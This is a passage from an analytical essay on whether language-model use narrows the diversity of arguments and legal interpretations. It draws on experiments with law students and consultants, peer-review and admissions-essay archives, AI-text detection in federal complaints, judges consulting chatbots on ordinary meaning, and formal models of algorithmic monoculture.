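$$C_m = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-k_j}{m}}{\binom{n}{m}}\right]$$

R is the number of arguments in the reference set, and k_j is the number of memos that make argument j. The fraction is the chance that no memo in a sample makes argument j. Argument 7, for example, appears in 76 per cent of samples of 20 memos written without a model, but in only 25 per cent of samples of 20 memos written with one.

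Memos written with a model contain 42 per cent more arguments on average, so they would probably get better grades. Yet as a group they cover a narrower range of arguments, because the extra ones are arguments that many students already made. Comparing all the memos from each group hides most of this loss, since the group with a model is twice as large. Researchers can check whether chance could explain the gap by shuffling the group labels many times and counting how often a gap as large appears.

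The trials are big enough to detect the loss of uncommon arguments but not of very rare ones. The table assumes that each trial divided its participants equally between conditions:

| Trial | Memos per condition on each task | Chance of missing an argument that 1 in 20 make | Chance of missing one that 1 in 100 make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | about 30 | 21% | 74% |
| Schwarcz and colleagues | about 42 | 12% | 66% |
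| Bednar and colleagues | about 50 | 8% | 61% |

Choi and colleagues say others may request their raw data, so their trial is a natural place to start. Students in *AI-Powered Lawyering* rotated through two AI tools and no AI, so researchers could test whether the two tools together cover more arguments than one. The test would be limited because both tools ran on OpenAI models, with Vincent AI using GPT-4o.

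The 2026 trial could show whether convergence persists after people stop using a model. If the students who had used Gemini for their summaries also made more similar arguments in the unaided memo, that would suggest it does. They could still consult those summaries, though, so the similarity might come from the summaries rather than from a lasting change in their thinking. The final step allows a simpler comparison of each student's memo before and after revising it with Gemini.

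### Whether expertise protects against convergence

Professional skill is not enough to prevent convergence. BCG hires about 1 per cent of its applicants, yet its consultants produced similar ideas when they used GPT-4. The experienced writers in Padmakumar and He's study also converged. Training in prompting may not help either, since consultants who took a prompting course kept more of GPT-4's text than those who only had access to the model.

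Knowing the subject may help more. The consultants analyse business cases for a living, though they don't design shoes, and most of those who used GPT-4 on the business case avoided its wrong answer. They could have done so by relying on their own judgment or by prompting the model to think again. But the case had a right answer that a careful reader could find. When several readings are defensible, an expert has less reason to reject the model's.

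That protection is limited, since more consultants in this case chose the wrong brand with GPT-4 than without it, even though those who took the course had seen an example of it failing at this kind of problem. Graders who did not know the right answer also found the wrong recommendations more coherent when the consultants had used GPT-4. A supervisor might therefore have trouble noticing that a well-argued memo is wrong.

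Trials with law students give mixed evidence about how AI's effect varies with skill. In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (2023), an earlier experiment by Choi and Schwarcz with law exams, GPT-4 helped the weakest students most, and the strongest did worse with it. In the 2026 trial, some strong memos also got worse under revision. If skilled writers had ignored unhelpful suggestions, their work would not have got worse. But a lower grade doesn't show that a memo became more similar to other people's.

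More uniform grades also do not mean more uniform arguments, because two memos can earn the same grade for different arguments. Candelon and colleagues report that consultants' scores varied less when they used GPT-4, but GPT-4 itself assigned the grades in that analysis. In the 2026 version, the human grades were slightly more spread out with the model (standard deviations of 0.52 and 0.61) than without it (0.45).

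A model could also widen a novice's range by teaching the subject. Schwarcz told Law360 that Gemini helped students understand the legal framework and the main authorities (*In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*). A student with a better grasp of the law might find arguments she would otherwise have missed. But if every student learned the same framework from the same model, they might all find the same arguments.

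Results from students may not carry over to judges. The legal scholar Eric Posner says in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones* that law students, like AI models, tend to apply rules rigidly, while judges also draw on judgment and experience. If so, unaided students may already use a narrower range of arguments than judges do, and a trial with students could understate how much a model would narrow judges' arguments. But experience might equally make judges less likely to adopt a model's reading.

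A direct test of whether expertise protects against convergence would give specialists and newcomers the same contested question and randomly let half of each group use a model. If the model narrowed the range of arguments less among specialists, that would suggest expertise is protective. The test would have to compare how much the model narrowed each group's range, rather than the final ranges, because specialists probably start with more arguments.

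## Text archives before and after language models came into use

Reviewers of the same scientific paper now make more of the same criticisms than they did a few years ago, and college applicants' essays have become more alike in their ideas. Both changes followed the spread of language models, and there is some evidence that the models contributed. Researchers have measured how much people use language models in law, but not whether legal arguments have become less varied.

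### What else can change between two dates

Archives hold what people wrote when something was at stake, a condition few experiments can reproduce. Researchers usually collect texts of one kind from before and after 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and compare their diversity. But other changes over the same years can cause a fall in diversity or hide one.

The writers in an archive may change over time. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026), a study of peer review, reports 75,674 reviews for the machine-learning conference ICLR for 2026 and 125,850 for 2027, so many of the later reviewers were probably new.

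Changes in topic can also make papers more alike. During the pandemic, about 190 terms became more common in scientific papers, mostly nouns such as "lockdown" and "mask", according to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. Papers from 2021 might have looked more alike than papers from 2019 simply because more of them were about Covid. The 454 words that stood out in 2024 were mostly verbs and adjectives that reflect style, which are easier to connect with language models.

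Longer texts are more likely to share a point, and the forms people fill in affect what they write. In 2023 ICLR's review form had a separate field for clarity, quality, novelty and reproducibility, and reviews of the same paper overlapped more that year. When Gusev deleted the field's contents and repeated the analysis, overlap fell by 1.1 percentage points. Deleting a different field from the 2024 reviews lowered their overlap by only 0.2 points.

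Detectors of AI text give widely different results. GigaCheck flagged 16.5 per cent of the ICLR 2026 reviews, and MELD flagged 44.6 per cent. A third detector, made by the company Pangram, put the share at 21 per cent, and *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) uses its labels.

Part of the disagreement comes from texts that people write and models polish. MELD flags almost no reviews from before 2023 and every review in a test set written entirely by models, but it also flags 39.5 per cent of human reviews that a model has only polished. If models wrote 20 per cent of reviews and polished another 40 per cent, MELD would flag about 36 per cent, the same as if models had written 36 per cent and polished none.

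The hardest problem is the lack of a comparison group without access to language models. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a study of US federal courts, Shah and Levy (2026) point out that all internet users gained access to each model at the same time. Researchers therefore have to compare writers' work with their own earlier work, or compare heavy users with light users, who may differ in other ways.

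### Reviewers who find the same problems

Gusev's study comes closest to counting arguments, because each criticism in a review is a reason to reject or revise a paper. It covers about 510,000 reviews from three machine-learning conferences and five journal sources. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, listed the separate problems that each review raised, then grouped those that matched across the reviews of one paper. The overlap between reviews A and B is

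$$o(A,B) = \frac{\text{problems that both reviews raise}}{\text{problems in the shorter list}}$$

If one review lists eight problems, another lists five, and one problem appears in both, the overlap is 1/5, or 20 per cent. The ICLR reviews for 2026 and 2027 allow the cleanest comparison over time, because Gusev collected both sets at the same stage of the process.

| | ICLR 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|
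| Average overlap between two reviews | 12.0% | 21.3% |
| Problems per review | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Problems that two reviews share | 0.61 | 1.10 |
| Different problems across three reviews | 19.9 | 19.0 |
| New problems that a third review adds | 6.12 | 5.46 |
| Reviews that MELD flags | 44.6% | 62.7% |
| Reviews that GigaCheck flags | 16.5% | 16.8% |

Overlap between reviewers' criticisms nearly doubled, but three reviewers together still found 95 per cent as many different problems as before, because so few criticisms had overlapped in 2026. Some of the extra agreement may help an editor, who can be more confident about a serious flaw that two reviewers have found.

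To examine the role of language models, Gusev compared reviews of the same paper, which rules out differences in topic, year and review form. In 2026 and 2027, two reviews that MELD flagged overlapped 4.5 points more than two it did not. The gap was 3.0 points in 2024 and 2025, and 5.4 points across the journals.

Two further tests support the result. Gusev had Luna rewrite pairs of older human reviews in its own style while keeping their content. This raised overlap by less than one point, so shared style can explain only part of the gap. Gusev also applied MELD to reviews from before ChatGPT and treated the highest-scoring 45 per cent as flagged. These reviews overlapped 3.3 points less than the others in 2020, and the difference was close to zero by 2023. The gap therefore does not arise only because people who naturally write like a model also raise common criticisms.

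The comparison still can't separate a model's effect from differences between the people who choose to use one. A hurried reviewer may be more likely both to use a model and to notice only the obvious problems.

It is also unclear how much of the rise in overlap from 2026 to 2027 is due to models. Overlap between two unflagged reviews rose from 10.8 to 14.5 per cent. If all pairs had risen by the same amount, average overlap would have increased by 3.7 points instead of 9.3. Gusev associates the other 5.6 points with flagged reviews, but calls this an accounting and not an estimate of cause. The share of reviews that GigaCheck flagged hardly changed while overlap nearly doubled, so either people used models in ways that GigaCheck missed, or something other than wider use caused the rise.

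One possible explanation for the rise in overlap is a change in the review form. The 2026 form asked for weaknesses, while the 2027 form asked for "critical weaknesses", which might have led reviewers to concentrate on the same main flaws. Stock complaints don't explain the rise, since overlap increased just as much when Gusev excluded criticisms about clarity, novelty and reproducibility.

The counts also depend on a model's judgment of which problems match. No human checked the grouping. Three other models repeated the whole process on a test sample, and all of them found a rise from 2026 to 2027. Overlap rose at the conferences ICML and NeurIPS and in the F1000 and PLOS journals, but it hardly changed at BMC Medicine.

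ICML 2026 may already offer a better comparison. According to Gusev, its organizers randomly assigned papers and reviewers to a policy that either banned language models or allowed limited use. Allowing them made reviews 5.5 to 7 per cent longer and left scores and decisions almost unchanged. Public records don't show which policy applied to each review, so only the organizers could compare the criticisms made under each. Any difference would probably understate the models' effect, because 22.5 per cent of surveyed reviewers under the ban said they had used one anyway.

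### Admissions essays with more varied words and less varied ideas

Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, compared personal statements that 372,793 applicants wrote before and after ChatGPT's release. They had registered their prediction in advance, which was that language models would make words more varied and ideas less so. They tested it separately on applicants to four US universities and measured diversity at three levels:

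- words within an essay, which became more varied;
- ideas in the sentences of one essay, which became less varied;
- the content of whole essays, which became more alike across applicants.

The last result matters most for the range of arguments because it concerns differences between people. Olmo 3's answers to contested questions showed the same combination of more varied words and less varied meaning after post-training.

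Raters did not notice that the ideas had become less varied. They judged the essays written after ChatGPT's release to be more creative, and the researchers' analysis attributed this to the more varied vocabulary, which outweighed the less varied ideas. The same happened when human or model raters considered many essays together. A supervising lawyer who reads a stack of well-worded memos might likewise overestimate the range of arguments in them.

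Other events could have changed the essays. In June 2023, as ChatGPT was spreading, the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions but left applicants free to write about how race had affected their lives. The ruling may have influenced what applicants chose to write about, which matters because Moon and colleagues found the strongest changes among minority applicants.

The controlled experiments help with this problem, since a court ruling can't explain a difference between people who write with and without AI at the same time. An earlier version of the paper, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, had one experiment, and the later version has three. In these experiments, using AI made the wording more varied and the ideas less varied, including among applicants from the archive. Moon and colleagues propose an explanation. When people write unaided,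 essays with more varied words tend to have more varied ideas, but this connection is weaker or even reversed in text by language models.

The experiments are good evidence that AI can cause the pattern in the archive, but they can't show how much of the change AI caused, because nobody knows how many applicants used it or how they used it.

Language also became more homogeneous after 2022 in a second archive, tens of thousands of admissions essays at one selective college. Times Higher Education's *Low-income students more likely to submit AI admissions essays* (2026) reports that the review of these essays also found that low-income students were more likely to submit essays written with AI. If AI use differs by income, a change in the mix of applicants could change the average essay even if each income group wrote as before.

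### Writing style and lost personal markers

The study of 880,000 texts that Zhivar Sourati's team published in August 2026 also compares writing from before and after language models came into use. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), the authors' version of that paper, reports how much the complexity of writing varied from text to text each month. The data were 318,490 stories from Reddit, 379,583 local news articles from Patch, and 80,238 computer-science abstracts from the preprint site arXiv.

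Comparing two averages would have been misleading, because variation was already changing before ChatGPT. The researchers instead fitted a line with a possible break at its release:

$$v_t = a + b\,t + c\,A_t + d\,(t-t_0)\,A_t$$

Here v_t is the variation at time t, t₀ is the release date, and A_t is 0 before the release and 1 after it. The coefficient b is the trend before the release, c is any immediate jump at the release, and d is the change in the trend afterward.

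In the arXiv abstracts, variation was already falling before ChatGPT's release (b = −0.0008), and the decline steepened afterwards (d = −0.0014) to nearly three times its earlier rate. On Reddit there was no clear earlier trend, but variation declined after the release. At Patch, variation dropped immediately, and the later change in trend was only just significant (p = 0.049). Reporters were only beginning to try ChatGPT then, so the immediate drop is hard to attribute to it, and something else may have changed at the site.

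The researchers also tested whether the amount of AI text in past months helped predict variation better than past variation alone. It did for arXiv and Reddit but not for Patch. The Reddit result is fragile because the test looked back 20 months with only 83 months of data. Even a reliable prediction would not prove that AI text caused the decline.

The team also tested how well programs could infer authors' personal characteristics from texts that models had rewritten. The programs were six percentage points less accurate on average than with the original texts, according to Nature Asia. Women used more negative-emotion words than men in the originals, by 0.25 standard deviations. After rewriting, the difference was 0.09 and no longer significant. Rewritten texts also tended to resemble those of older, male and politically liberal authors.

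Some of the markers the researchers describe as weakened barely changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use fell from 0.064 to 0.055, a tiny difference but enough to lose statistical significance. Other markers persisted, including the link between neuroticism and negative-emotion words. These results concern clues to who wrote a text, not the arguments in it.

More uniform style can also be an improvement. *Bridging Language Barriers* (2025) examined more than a million arXiv abstracts and inferred from authors' names whether they were native English speakers. After ChatGPT's release, the two groups became more similar in vocabulary diversity. The paper suggests that language models may be helping non-native speakers compete on more equal terms. If editors can follow their English more easily, they may take more of their arguments seriously, so the range of arguments editors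 consider could grow even as style becomes more uniform.

Some archives of abstracts show no clear change. In a University of Padua thesis, Raccuglia examined more than 60,000 abstracts from 2020 to 2024 and found no significant convergence in vocabulary or overall meaning, though writing style had changed. Abstracts leave out most of the reasons and qualifications in the full papers.

### A null result that could not have found lost arguments

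Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025), in *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization*, compared random samples of roughly 30,000 online news articles each from 2018 and 2024. They measured vocabulary variety in three ways and counted words that language models overuse, such as "delve". They also split each year's articles in half and compared the halves to see how large a difference chance could produce.

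| | 2018 | 2024 | Change | Difference between halves of one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATTR (higher means more varied) | 0.88011 | 0.88121 | 0.00110 | 0.00109 |
| Maas (lower means more varied) | 0.01469 | 0.01482 | 0.00013 | 0.00016 |
| MTLD (higher means more varied) | 214.45 | 254.65 | 40.20 | 5.06 |
| Words typical of language models | 0.230% | 0.347% | 0.117 points | 0.016 points |

Two of the measures changed about as much as expected by chance. The third rose much more, indicating greater variety. The researchers concluded that language models had influenced the articles without making their vocabulary less diverse.

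The study provides almost no evidence about arguments, because all three measures compare words within a single article. If someone replaced every article from 2024 with copies of one article whose scores matched that year's averages, the sample would contain only one argument, but its average scores would stay the same. To detect a loss of arguments, the researchers would have needed to compare articles with one another. Fitterer and colleagues suspect that their measures can't detect even a loss of vocabulary across a large collection.

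A suitable measure might still have found little, because most news articles contain no detectable AI text. Pangram's *Is AI Writing the News?* reports that University of Maryland researchers ran the company's detector on 186,507 articles from 1,528 US newspapers between June and September 2025 and found that about 9 per cent were partly or wholly AI-generated. The share was 9.3 per cent at smaller papers and 1.7 per cent at those with a circulation above 100,000.

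AI use was also concentrated in subjects that involve little argument. Weather articles had an average AI likelihood of 27.7 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent for crime, law and justice. Opinion pages matter more for the range of arguments. At the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post, 4.5 per cent of opinion pieces contained AI text, making opinion pieces 6.4 times as likely to contain it as the same papers' news articles. Guest contributors used AI more than staff writers did. These figures measure only AI use, not whether the opinions on those pages have become more alike.

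### AI text in federal complaints

The evidence from courts also concerns how much language models are used. Shah and Levy ran an AI detector on a random sample of 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a civil case, filed in US federal courts between 2019 and early 2026. The detector flagged 1.0 per cent of complaints from 2023 and 18.0 per cent of those from early 2026. It made only one false detection in 800 checks on older complaints, so false detections are unlikely to explain the rise.

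*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) makes an independent estimate for people who sue without a lawyer, using 12,842 complaints in civil rights and "other statutory" cases. Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on uniform sentence length, frequent use of words common in model output, and varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored highly, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the earlier share of high-scoring complaints from the later share. The increase was 13.9 percentage points for complaints that people drafted freely and 4.3 points for those on standard court forms.

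These estimates are not comparable enough to average. Shah and Levy's figure covers civil complaints in general in early 2026, while Cohen-Sasson's covers a narrower group over almost three years, and fewer people were using AI at the start of that period. But two different methods both showed a substantial rise.

Cohen-Sasson's flag would be a poor way to select complaints for a test of narrowing. It is based partly on uniform sentence length, so the flagged complaints would look uniform in style by construction. They also contain more legal citations, with a median of 6.01 per thousand words compared with 4.40 in unflagged complaints from the same period. The extra citations might support additional arguments, or they might be more authorities for the same argument.

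Courts may never consider many of these arguments closely. Among finished cases, 47.8 per cent of those with flagged complaints ended before the defendant had answered, compared with 39.0 per cent of the others. A change in what complaints argue could therefore affect how courts read the law less than one would expect from the number of filings.

### How a change in who sues distorts the count

For about two decades, people without a lawyer brought roughly 11 per cent of federal civil cases, excluding those from prisoners. Shah and Levy put the share at 16.8 per cent in fiscal year 2025. The increase was largest in fields where the main task is to tell a well-organized story, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and almost absent in specialized fields such as patents.

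A change in who files complaints could by itself make arguments look more or less varied. Two invented cases each have 1,000 complaints from before language models came into use and 1,000 from after, with the number from self-represented litigants rising from 110 to 170. In the earlier period, lawyers divide their complaints evenly among five arguments. The table gives the Simpson effective number of arguments for each case.

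| | Lawyers' complaints | All complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Self-represented litigants all use one of the lawyers' arguments, and nobody changes | 5.00 to 5.00 | 4.77 to 4.48 |
| Each self-represented litigant makes a different argument, and lawyers' arguments narrow | 5.00 to 4.55 | 6.31 to 6.59 |

In the first case, a researcher who pooled all the complaints would report a loss of variety even though nobody had changed what they argue. In the second, lawyers shift towards two of the five arguments, making the split 30, 25, 15, 15 and 15 per cent, but the pooled measure of variety rises because people without lawyers file more unusual complaints.

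Court records show who had a lawyer, so lawyers' filings can be counted separately, which solves this part of the problem. But this doesn't make self-represented litigants comparable over time, because that group has probably changed too. Cohen-Sasson found that 79.4 per cent of flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70.2 per cent of unflagged ones. Some of these people might never have sued without AI. If so, their complaints would add arguments that courts would not otherwise have received, even if they all used the same model.

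### What judges say about their own use

Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. Of these, 61.6 per cent had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4 per cent did so weekly or daily (Thomsen, 2026, *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*).

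The headline figure represents 69 judges who reported using AI, and it depends heavily on who answered. If none of the 390 judges who did not reply used AI, the share of the sample using it would be 14 per cent, and if all did, 91 per cent. Both extremes are unlikely, but judges with strong views about AI may have been more willing to respond.

The reported rate of AI use also depends on the question. According to the legal news site LawNext, 50.9 per cent of judges said they did not use AI in their work when the survey asked what they used it for, but only 38.4 per cent reported never using any of the listed tools. The most common tool was the one built into Westlaw, a research service that many lawyers already use, and some judges may not think of a feature inside a legal database as AI.

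Thirty per cent of the judges used AI for legal research, while only 1.8 per cent, or about two judges, used it to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases. But AI research tools could influence which precedents and interpretations a judge considers, and a search for AI-written text in her opinions would not detect that. Clerks and other staff reportedly used AI more than the judges did, and judges may not know about all of that use.

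Nobody appears to have published a count of the distinct arguments in briefs or judicial opinions before and after language models came into use. Tools for such a count are becoming available. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), for example, applies classifiers of legal argument types to 300,000 Czech court decisions.

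## How a narrowed range of interpretations could become entrenched

A narrowed range of interpretations is entrenched if it persists after its cause is gone. If lawyers stopped using language models, a reading that the models had crowded out might return within months, or earlier court rulings might keep it out. Nobody has traced a legal reading from a model's default answer to a binding precedent. But courts entrench readings even without models, and some judges have begun asking models what legal words mean.

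### One reading where several are defensible

Ambiguity collapse, where a model settles on one of several legitimate readings, bypasses the arguments through which people would normally choose between them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sort the risks by whether they affect how people deliberate, the answers people receive, or the wider system of institutions and shared vocabulary. Three of the risks bear most directly on entrenchment:

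- *Interpretive lock-in* occurs when an early reading becomes the default because later documents, tools and routines depend on it. For example, a model might translate a deliberately ambiguous phrase in only one of its senses, and later editions might copy the translation.
- *Monoculture* occurs when different models resolve a term in the same way. Users then meet no rival reading and may not realize that the term was ever ambiguous.
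- *Displacement of interpretive authority* occurs when the power to settle meaning moves from judges and other accountable people to the companies that build models. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, arguing that private interests shape what models say.

Lock-in and monoculture can reinforce each other, because people need a rival reading before they can question the usual one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that courts have ways to avoid settling a question too early. A judge can limit a ruling to the dispute at hand, or use doctrines such as ripeness to postpone a ruling until the wider debate has matured.

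The paper is conceptual and gives examples of each risk, but it doesn't measure how often any of them occurs. It also lists the opposite risk to monoculture, in which models give different groups different readings and people talk past one another. The taxonomy therefore doesn't predict whether models will make interpretations more uniform.

### From a default answer to a precedent

A model's default reading would have to pass through several stages to become entrenched in law. The table shows these stages for the reading that "vehicle" does not cover an ambulance in an emergency.

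| Stage | What would happen | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | A model gives this reading, and most lawyers keep it | Experiments show that writers keep much of a model's text, but none has counted readings in legal drafts |
| Filing | Few briefs mention the rival reading, that an emergency defence defeats the rule | Detectors flag more federal complaints than before, but nobody has counted their arguments |
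| Decision | A judge adopts the reading that most briefs share | Some judges have consulted models, but in the best-known case the court decided on another ground |
| Precedent or template | Later courts follow the decision, and law firms copy it into standard documents | Strong for precedents, though from cases without AI |
| Sources | Later lawyers and models learn from the decision and its copies | Conjecture for legal readings |

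An interpretation could fail to advance at any stage, so the whole sequence may be unlikely for any one question. But models answer questions about many terms, and a single court decision can set a precedent.

### Judges who ask a model what words mean

American judges often interpret a legal text by its "ordinary meaning", the way an ordinary speaker of English would understand it. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a case in the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, a contractor had installed an in-ground trampoline and wanted his insurer to cover a claim over an injury. His policy covered "landscaping" without defining it. Judge Kevin Newsom consulted several dictionaries and found no single test for what counts as landscaping, so it was unclear whether the work must be natural or done for looks.

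One of his clerks then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The answer covered aesthetic and practical purposes, and its examples included paths, fences and plants. Asked directly about the trampoline, ChatGPT replied that installing one "can be considered a part of landscaping". Google's Bard gave a more equivocal answer.

The federal judges decided the case on the contractor's insurance application, not on the answers. He had said in the application that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama's highest court treats an application as part of the policy. Newsom thought that court had misread the relevant statute, but the federal judges had to follow its reading, so the outcome depended on an interpretation that people had entrenched.

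Newsom published his questions and the answers in a separate opinion, where he proposed models as one aid alongside dictionaries. He also reported that ChatGPT gave only the usual meaning of "toboggan," a sled, although the word also means a knitted cap in parts of the United States. Newsom suggested that users adjust their questions to the context, which helps a judge who already suspects that a regional meaning exists.

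Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that asking a model for the ordinary meaning assumes there is one correct answer. A judge would normally compare rival definitions and give reasons for choosing one. Their objection would apply even if the model were perfectly reliable. It is weaker against Newsom, who compared definitions and disclosed his method, than against a judge who copied the model's answer without saying so.

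A few months later, Newsom tried again in *United States v. Deleon*, for which Judge Rosenbaum (2024) wrote the main opinion. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier for about a minute without touching him. Federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each what the phrase ordinarily means. The wording varied, but all 30 answers centred on bodily force, a device or a physical barrier.

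Newsom took the agreement as a reason for confidence. Carissa Chen, a researcher on a panel with him, suggested that agreement across models and prompts might identify the rare cases where people agree too, such as whether a car is a vehicle, according to Harvard Law School's account of the discussion. But models also converge on open questions where people differ, as the comparisons with human essayists showed. Thirty matching answers from three similarly trained models are therefore much weaker evidence than 30 matching answers from independently chosen people. The interpretation in *Deleon* had better support because Rosenbaum reached much the same meaning from dictionaries.

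### How stable the models' readings are

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025, *Prompting from the bench*) tested whether models interpret a policy the same way when the question changes form. They asked 15 models whether the policy covered the loss in 138 invented insurance disputes that each depended on the meaning of a word or phrase. Each question had nine versions. Some reversed the order of "yes or no", and others asked whether the model disagreed that the customer was covered.

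Of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only nine produced the same verdict under all nine versions of the question. This makes some models look more erratic than they were. GPT-4 gave the same verdict under at least seven versions in 125 of the 138 disputes, and one version contained a double negative that people also find hard. By contrast, three small models each gave the same verdict regardless of the dispute when asked the plainest version.

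The researchers also compared the models with more than 1,300 people, about 30 for each dispute, and GPT-4 came closest to their judgments. Its answers to the plainest question explained 60 per cent of the variation in how many people thought the policy applied. They also predicted the majority's verdict 83 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for always predicting coverage. In one dispute, an artist filled a bathtub with paint, and it cracked and leaked. Her policy covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". Only 17 per cent of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage. A court that took the model's answer as the ordinary meaning would have adopted a reading that most of the people surveyed rejected.

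These results may not hold for the assistants that lawyers use today. Apart from GPT-4, the models were base models or had little post-training, and all are now old. Chen tested 16 commercial models on 100 questions of interpretation, with more than 800,000 queries, and also found that answers changed over time and in response to irrelevant statements, such as one about the best colour. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) is more favourable, reporting that models can correctly supply missing contract terms when the goal is to find what the parties would have written. But that task has a right answer, so success doesn't show how a model handles a term with several defensible readings.

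A model's reading of a legal text can change with small changes in the prompt. If lawyers phrase their own questions, they will get different readings, which works against entrenchment. Opposing lawyers can also look for a wording that produces the answer they want. But if a court or firm adopts one standard prompt, everyone there may get the same reading, even if a slightly different prompt would have produced another.

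### How a small shift adds up

Even a default that moves only some drafts at a time can make an argument rare. Suppose 10 per cent of briefs on a question use a particular argument. In each cycle of drafting, a model moves 20 per cent of the briefs that would have used other arguments to its default. If s is the share that moves, an argument that starts at x₀ falls after t cycles to

$$x_t = x_0(1-s)^t$$

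After five cycles the share is 10 × 0.8⁵ = 3.3 per cent, and after ten it is 1.1 per cent. The table also gives the chance that a judge or textbook writer who reads 50 randomly chosen briefs never sees the argument.

| | Share of briefs | Chance that none of 50 briefs uses it |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 0.5% |
| After five cycles | 3.3% | 19% |
| After ten cycles | 1.1% | 58% |

If the lawyers then stopped using the model, the argument would stay at 1.1 per cent. The narrowing would be entrenched, but this result depends on the assumption that no one returns to the argument. If lawyers instead added the argument to a further 1 per cent of all briefs in every cycle, perhaps after finding it in a treatise, its share would fall only to 6.6 per cent after five cycles and 5.5 per cent after ten, and would never drop below 5 per cent. If they stopped using the model after ten cycles,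 the share would be back above 10 per cent within five more.

How often lawyers rediscover a rarer argument matters as much as the size of the model's influence, and it depends on whether they still read sources that contain the argument. Nobody has measured the rate of rediscovery or the model's influence for legal arguments.

### What the formal models of monoculture show

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that widespread reliance on one algorithm, which they called "algorithmic monoculture", can leave a group worse off even when the algorithm helps each person who uses it. In *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*, Corbo (2026) applies the idea to law and warns that courts sharing one system would make the same mistakes and could set bad precedents.

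In an invented example, five appeal courts face the same question. Working alone, each picks the better of two readings 70 per cent of the time, while a model picks it 80 per cent of the time. Every court that wants to decide well therefore has a reason to follow the model.

| | Courts decide independently | All follow the model |
|---|---|---|
| One particular court picks the better reading | 70% | 80% |
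| Most of the five pick it | 84% | 80% |
| At least one picks it | 99.8% | 80% |

The last row matters most for entrenchment, because if even one court adopts the better reading, a higher court can compare the two readings. Real courts read one another's decisions, so they are less independent than this example assumes, and the true loss would be smaller.

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model how writers change over repeated use of an assistant. Their model concerns style, such as word choice and sentence structure, and they exclude reasoning from its scope. Each writer has a fixed preferred style r_i and conforms to the assistant's style q with strength λ, between 0 and 1. In the long run, the writer's style becomes

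$$p_i = (1-\lambda)\,r_i + \lambda\,q$$

We can try the same arithmetic on readings of the park rule. Suppose the north office would use reading A in 80 per cent of its briefs and the south office in 30 per cent. A model uses A 90 per cent of the time, and both offices conform to it with λ = 0.5.

| Assistant | North uses A | South uses A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
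| Shared and fixed | 85% | 60% | 25 points |
| Shared and updated on both offices' briefs | 67.5% | 42.5% | 25 points |
| Personalized | 71.7% | 38.3% | 33.3 points |

Updating the shared assistant changes the norm but not the gap between the two offices. A fixed assistant pulls both offices towards its preference, so A's average share rises from 55 to 72.5 per cent. An assistant that keeps learning from the two offices settles at their average of 55 per cent. The gap is the same in both cases because everyone is assumed to conform equally. In simulations where some writers conformed more than others, Thejaswi and colleagues found less variety with the updated assistant than with the fixed one.

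A personalized assistant learns partly from its own user. If ρ is the share of new feedback that comes from that user, the original gap shrinks to

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\rho\lambda}$$

of its size. The table uses ρ = 0.5, which preserves two thirds of the gap. At ρ = 1 the whole gap would survive. But personalization works by feeding each office more of what it already writes, so it protects differences between offices without helping either one discover the other's reading.

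These results show narrowing but not entrenchment, because writers in the model never lose their preferred style and would return to it if they stopped using the assistant. In the earlier calculation without rediscovery, a lawyer who moved to the default never moved back. The first assumption is closer to the truth if lawyers form their views before consulting a language model, and the second is closer if they learn the law from one.

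Thejaswi and colleagues also model how much writers would choose to conform. Writers gain from being easy to read, lose by abandoning their own style, and benefit when others write differently. They ignore the benefit their own distinctiveness gives others, so they conform more than is best for the group. With weights of 3, 1 and 1 on these three considerations, writers choose a degree of conformity of λ = 0.67 when 0.5 would be best, which leaves less than half of the ideal variety. If nobody values others' distinctiveness, the same choice does no harm. The weights are invented, but the idea fits the experiment in which bonuses for originality made AI-assisted pitches more varied.

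### Why rival readings survive, and when they don't

A party that would lose under a model's default interpretation needs a different argument, so its lawyers have a reason to look for one. In *Snell*, the contractor's lawyers supplied several broad definitions of landscaping long before the judge used ChatGPT. This incentive is probably law's best protection against a narrowed range of interpretations, and journalism and consulting often lack it.

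The adversarial process preserves disagreement about outcomes better than it preserves the variety of reasons for each outcome. A lawyer who wants the ambulance admitted can argue that "vehicle" doesn't cover it or that an emergency defence applies. The opposing lawyer has no reason to raise either argument. If every lawyer for the ambulance service relied on the model's reading of "vehicle", the emergency defence could disappear from the briefs even though the two sides still disagreed about the outcome. The protection also requires an opponent, and many of the cases that Cohen-Sasson studied ended before the defendant answered.

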